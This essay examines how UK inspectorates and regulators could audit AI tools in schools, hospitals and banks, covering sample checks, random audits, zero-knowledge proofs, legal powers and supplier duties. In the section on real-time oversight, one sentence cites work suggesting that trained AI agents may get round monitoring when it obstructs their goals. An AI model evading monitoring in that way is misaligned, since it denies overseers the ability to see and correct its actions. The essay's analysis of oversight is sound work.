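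Ofsted's approach suits the lesson-planning assistant because a teacher reads the plan before using it, inspectors can watch the lesson, and the school can drop the tool within a week. It is a poor fit for child protection summaries, although Ofsted chose them as one of its two examples. A sample check of the summaries would be inexpensive. Ofsted could compare 20 summaries with the chair's notes in each of about 150 local authorities, making about 3,000 comparisons. If it found no serious omissions, it could rule out a national rate above about one in 1,000.

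A hospital learns within days which patients had sepsis, but a missed case can be fatal, and good doctors can hide the failures of a poor sepsis-alert tool by catching the cases it misses. The hospital could first run the tool for a few weeks, recording its alerts without showing them to anyone, and then compare the alerts with the diagnoses. Doctors can't correct or act on alerts they don't see, so the comparison measures the tool's performance alone.

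AI agents that move customers' savings look safe when each account is considered separately, because a bank can usually return money that an agent moved wrongly. Mills points out that if enough customers used such agents, money could in theory move continuously as each agent looked for the best deal. If thousands of agents moved money out of the same bank on one morning, refunding individual customers would not undo the damage. A supervisor would need to test the agents together beforehand.

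### Arrangements between the extremes

Most of these uses need more scrutiny than reading outcome figures but less than a full system audit. A register of the tools each organisation uses is probably the cheapest addition. It would let an inspectorate pool results by tool and version, and notice when two schools had the same unusual experience. The government already publishes records of algorithmic tools in the public sector. Ofsted's entry for its survey summariser has fields for any outside supplier, including its company number, role and access to data, and for the method of purchase. Schools would need a shorter form. If 20,000 schools each spent two hours a year on it, that would take 40,000 hours, or about 25 full-time jobs. Developers' billing records could supply much of the information at lower cost.

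Compulsory logs would solve many tracing problems, but their main drawback is the loss of privacy. Under a sensible rule, organisations might keep scores, version numbers and staff corrections for years, but delete conversations after a few weeks unless somebody has raised a concern. A single retention period for every tool would be too short for savings advice and longer than necessary for absence scores.

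One body could also test products on behalf of many inspectorates. If 2,000 schools each spend half a day testing the same chatbot, that takes 1,000 days in total, and they mostly repeat one another's work. A specialist team might do the job better in ten days. But if that team missed a fault, every school would rely on the same mistake. The team also couldn't see how each school had set up the product, so an inspector would still have to check, for example, whether somebody had switched off a filter.

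An organisation that buys a tool for many sites can choose some at random to start first. If a group of 30 schools starts with ten, it can compare them fairly with the other twenty. The delay protects two thirds of its pupils from a bad tool in the first term, but it also makes them wait a term for a good one, and 30 schools are too few to reveal a small harm. Inspectorates can rarely arrange a staggered start because they arrive after the purchase, so the buyer or the ministry would have to.

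Deep audits cost more, so an inspectorate has to choose its targets. Suppose 1,000 tools are in use and 50 of them do harm. An outcome signal, such as a jump in complaints, flags 60% of the harmful tools and 10% of the harmless ones. The inspectorate would then audit 125 tools (30 harmful and 95 harmless). Auditing 125 tools chosen at random would find only about six harmful ones.

However, the other 20 harmful tools produce no signal, so an inspectorate that audits only in response to signals will never examine them. Auditing a random sample of 60 from the 875 tools without a signal would probably find one or two. This would be an inefficient way to catch faults, but it would show the inspectorate that its signals miss some harmful tools. If the 60 audits found none, the inspectorate could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the tools without a signal were harmful.

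Random audits may also deter developers from skipping tests. If a developer saves £50,000 by skipping its tests and has a 5% chance of an audit that would expose this, it gains on average unless the penalty exceeds £1 million. An inspectorate with no power over developers can't impose any penalty, but it could publish the result so that customers can choose to leave.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

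Developers resist deep audits partly because they would have to reveal the model. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for using such proofs in AI audits. Its example is a lender that must prove to an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model.

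The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the files that define the model. Any change to the files changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the model from the code. The lender then runs the model on an application from a set the regulator has approved. Its software produces a score and a proof that the committed model gave that score for an application in the set. The auditor can check the proof months later without seeing the model's weights.

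For a simple scoring formula with 110 parameters, one version of the software took about 0.6 seconds to make a proof and 0.15 seconds to check it. Running the formula without a proof took about five millionths of a second, so making the proof took roughly 100,000 times as long. The largest model that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, took about eight seconds. Language models are much larger, and even a weaker method they cite, which needs less computation, took 22 seconds to produce a single token (a fragment of text) from a model with 7 billion parameters.

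Proving only some decisions reduces the computing time. When the lender proved one in a hundred at random, the average for the scoring formula fell to about 6 milliseconds per decision. Scaramuzza and colleagues also report figures for one in 1,000, but each of their runs had only 300 inputs, so most would have contained no proof. Secure hardware, which runs the model in a sealed part of a chip, is much faster than proving. In the studies Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, it at most roughly doubled the running time, but the auditor has to trust the chipmaker. A third option divides the computation between several parties so that none sees the whole. It can require gigabytes of communication for one result, and it fails if the parties collude.

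A proof that the lender used the approved model doesn't show that the model is fair. The model that charges extra to people who don't shop around would pass every time. Researchers have also designed proofs about fairness and training data, but Scaramuzza and colleagues evaluated only proofs that a model had calculated its output correctly. They also acknowledge a "deployment integrity gap", meaning that a lender could commit to the audited model and run another one on its customers, just as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently on the road than in emissions tests. A regulator could narrow the gap by picking real customers at random and requiring the lender to prove that the committed model gives the rate in each customer's offer letter.

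The method already works for a loan formula on a desktop computer, though Scaramuzza and colleagues have not yet tried their framework in industry. It is far too slow for a tutoring chatbot, and an inspector would learn more by talking to the chatbot for an afternoon.

### What UK regulators are allowed to examine

The FCA has strong powers to look inside the firms it regulates. When it orders a review by a skilled person, it sets the scope and the firm pays. It seldom does this for technology. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, it used the power 31 times that year. Twelve reviews were about financial crime, and one fell under technology and information management, though reviews in other categories may also have covered a model. In 26 of the 31 cases, the firm appointed the skilled person. The 19 reviews that finished during the year cost £47.6 million, or about £2.5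 million each. A large bank can afford that, but a small lender might not survive it, so these reviews are not a routine check on AI.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can inspect the developers of school software. Data Protection Report's *UK data protection reform* (2025) explains that the ICO can use an assessment notice to enter an organisation's premises, have the organisation direct it to particular documents and observe how the organisation handles personal data. The ICO can serve the notice on a controller, which decides how to use the data, or on a processor, which handles the data for someone else. A company that runs an absence predictor for a school will usually be one or the other.

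The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* says the ICO can now make an organisation commission and pay for a report, much as the FCA can, and can require people to attend interviews. Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* says both powers took effect on 5 February 2026, when the law also lifted a restriction on serving assessment notices on Ofsted itself. When the ICO updated its guide, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*, in June, its guidance on enforcement was still a draft, but the ICO said it would use the new powers where necessary in the most serious cases.

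The ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026) shows what a regulator can find with this reach. In 2024 and 2025 the ICO audited 28 companies whose products are widely used in UK schools. According to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*, nearly three quarters could not prove that their additional use of data was fair. DIGIT reports that the ICO made 596 recommendations and the companies accepted 98% of them. The ICO also found that many of the companies did not fully understand how children's data moved through their own products.

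Attendance and exam figures would not have revealed any of this, and a school could hardly have checked what its supplier hadn't told it. But the ICO did not name the companies, so a head teacher can't find out whether the school's own supplier was among them. The ICO's remit also covers only data protection, so its audits don't assess whether an AI maths tutor teaches the subject effectively.

Ofsted has more power inside a school than it uses. Under the Education Act 2005, the chief inspector can enter a school and copy relevant records, and can do the same at outside providers that teach the school's pupils aged about 15 and over. The Act also entitles inspectors to "inspect and check the operation of" any computer used with those records, and to require help from people concerned with operating it. On a plain reading, an inspector could ask the attendance lead to log in to the absence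 predictor and show how the score changes when a pupil's history is shorter.

So Ofsted leaves the tools alone partly by choice, though it did not choose its lack of reach over developers. The Act's wording suits a computer in the school office, and it is unclear whether it covers software that a developer runs on its own servers. These sections do not let Ofsted enter a developer's premises or demand its test results, whereas authorities under the EU AI Act can require a high-risk system's documentation.

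### Who has the skills?

A legal power is of little use without people who can interpret the information it produces. The FCA, the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) are among the best-equipped regulators in the country, and they work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In April, DRCF (2026) described a group in which their specialists share skills in auditing AI. Their work was still at a fairly early stage. They had spent one session comparing their legal powers and another on how to use those powers to get useful information from firms, and they planned to explore live tests, and tests with artificial data, later in the year.

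Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* says that other regulators have fewer resources and less technical expertise for AI. FE Week reported that Ofsted, which isn't a member of the forum, promised in its 2024 policy to develop inspectors' knowledge of AI. Knowing how schools use AI would help inspectors ask better questions, but testing a model for bias takes a specialist. Pooling specialists is an old idea. For The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, commissioned by the government's Office for AI, researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes about whether they needed shared knowledge and resources. The forum's group does some of this pooling, and it invites regulators outside the four to get in touch.

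AI may reduce the skilled work that testing requires. IT Brief UK describes an FCA pilot in which language models acted as customers and clicked through firms' websites, looking for "sludge", or design that makes it hard for people to do what they want. The models could do a large share of the work, though staff had to design the prompts carefully. This is black-box testing without the firm's help. A similar program could pose as a thousand twelve-year-olds to test a tutoring chatbot, though someone would still have to read a sample of the conversations to check that the program identified bad answers correctly.

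### Duties for suppliers and oversight in real time

Reed and colleagues think rules aimed only at user organisations are unlikely to work for autonomous AI, because suppliers often have the knowledge and control. They would keep user organisations, such as schools and banks, primarily responsible but give suppliers duties too. Their least demanding proposal is for regulators to publish guidance on what information organisations should get from a supplier. A supplier could still refuse, but refusing is harder when every customer asks for the same information. Ofsted or the Department for Education could publish such guidance for schools next term without a new law. It could list, for example, the version history, known faults and test results for small groups of pupils.

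Finance already has a heavier option, the Critical Third Parties regime, which dates from 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents, and regulators review it annually. Reed and colleagues expect all the major suppliers of foundation models to become candidates. They warn that foreign governments may object and that suppliers could face contradictory rules from different countries. The regime is also designed to address disruption, so a model that worked reliably but overcharged pensioners would raise no concern under it.

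Reed and colleagues also want reviewers to oversee systems while they are running, with real-time access to logs, test results and documentation, a clear route for reporting problems and perhaps the power to suspend a system. They think only automation would make this practical, and point to Mills's recommendation that the FCA consider using AI agents to help supervise firms. But they cite work suggesting that training may teach agents to get round monitoring when it obstructs their goal.

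Their point about technical limits seems more useful to most organisations. They argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards can't be enough, and that the organisation should restrict what the agent is able to do. A bank could limit its savings agent to £500 a day and to accounts in the customer's own name. The agent's mistakes would then be smaller and easier to reverse, so the bank could rely more on outcomes and examine the model less.

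Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI's decisions should be at least as good as a human's in the same situation. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard for self-driving cars, and professionals already know how to assess one another. But an AI can match humans on average while its errors are distributed differently. For example, a model that replaces twenty loan officers will refuse the same people every time.

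They accept that regulators may lack the expertise to combine so much information and spot risks across a whole sector. Since most of the experts probably work for the big AI providers, they suggest that the law might require those companies to do the analysis. That would put the skills to use, but it would fail the condition that someone else should measure the results. (Microsoft funded the project that produced the paper, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is worth knowing.)

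### The objections

The most obvious objection to examining systems is cost, which depends heavily on the kind of examination. A few days of black-box testing might be justified for a tool that predicts absence, but a £2.5 million review would not be. A fixed charge also favours large developers. A £50,000 audit adds £10 per school for a company with 5,000 customers and £1,000 for one with 50. Publicly funding a central tester would avoid this disparity by shifting the cost to taxpayers.

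Duplicated work is already a problem in the EU. Reed and colleagues say that data protection law, the AI Act, and rules on consumer credit, investment and equality can all apply to one bank's credit scoring, and that regulators applying them ask incompatible questions about the same system. A bias that a bank finds while monitoring for one regulator can become evidence of a breach for two others, which gives the bank a reason not to look. Regulators could share a single set of test results and be more lenient with firms that report their own faults. The ICO already promises in its enforcement policy to take self-reporting into account.

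Lost innovation deserves more weight than supporters of auditing usually give it. Suppose a sepsis tool would save one life a month in each of 50 hospitals. Delaying it for a six-month audit would lead to 300 deaths that the tool would have prevented. If the tool would instead cause one death a month in each hospital, the same audit would save 300 lives. Nobody knows beforehand which kind of tool it is, but a four-week silent trial, about a sixth as long as the audit, could establish whether its alerts are accurate. Monitoring can discourage innovation too. Mills warns that a regulator that sees every small anomaly in near real time will have to decide which ones to ignore, or firms may stop taking reasonable risks.

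Finally, a passed audit can give false assurance. EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told Parliament that schools assume the technology they adopt is safe when nobody has shown that it is. It wants auditors to test how systems behave and rely less on documents, though it would presumably welcome the extra work. Testing behaviour is better, but the result still depends on the measure chosen. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the software was biased because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than White ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both sides used the same data, so an auditor could have passed or failed COMPAS depending on which definition of fairness the contract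 specified.

A certificate should state the version and measures it covers and its expiry date. It should also list what the auditor did not test, because a head teacher who sees only "passed" will quite reasonably stop checking.
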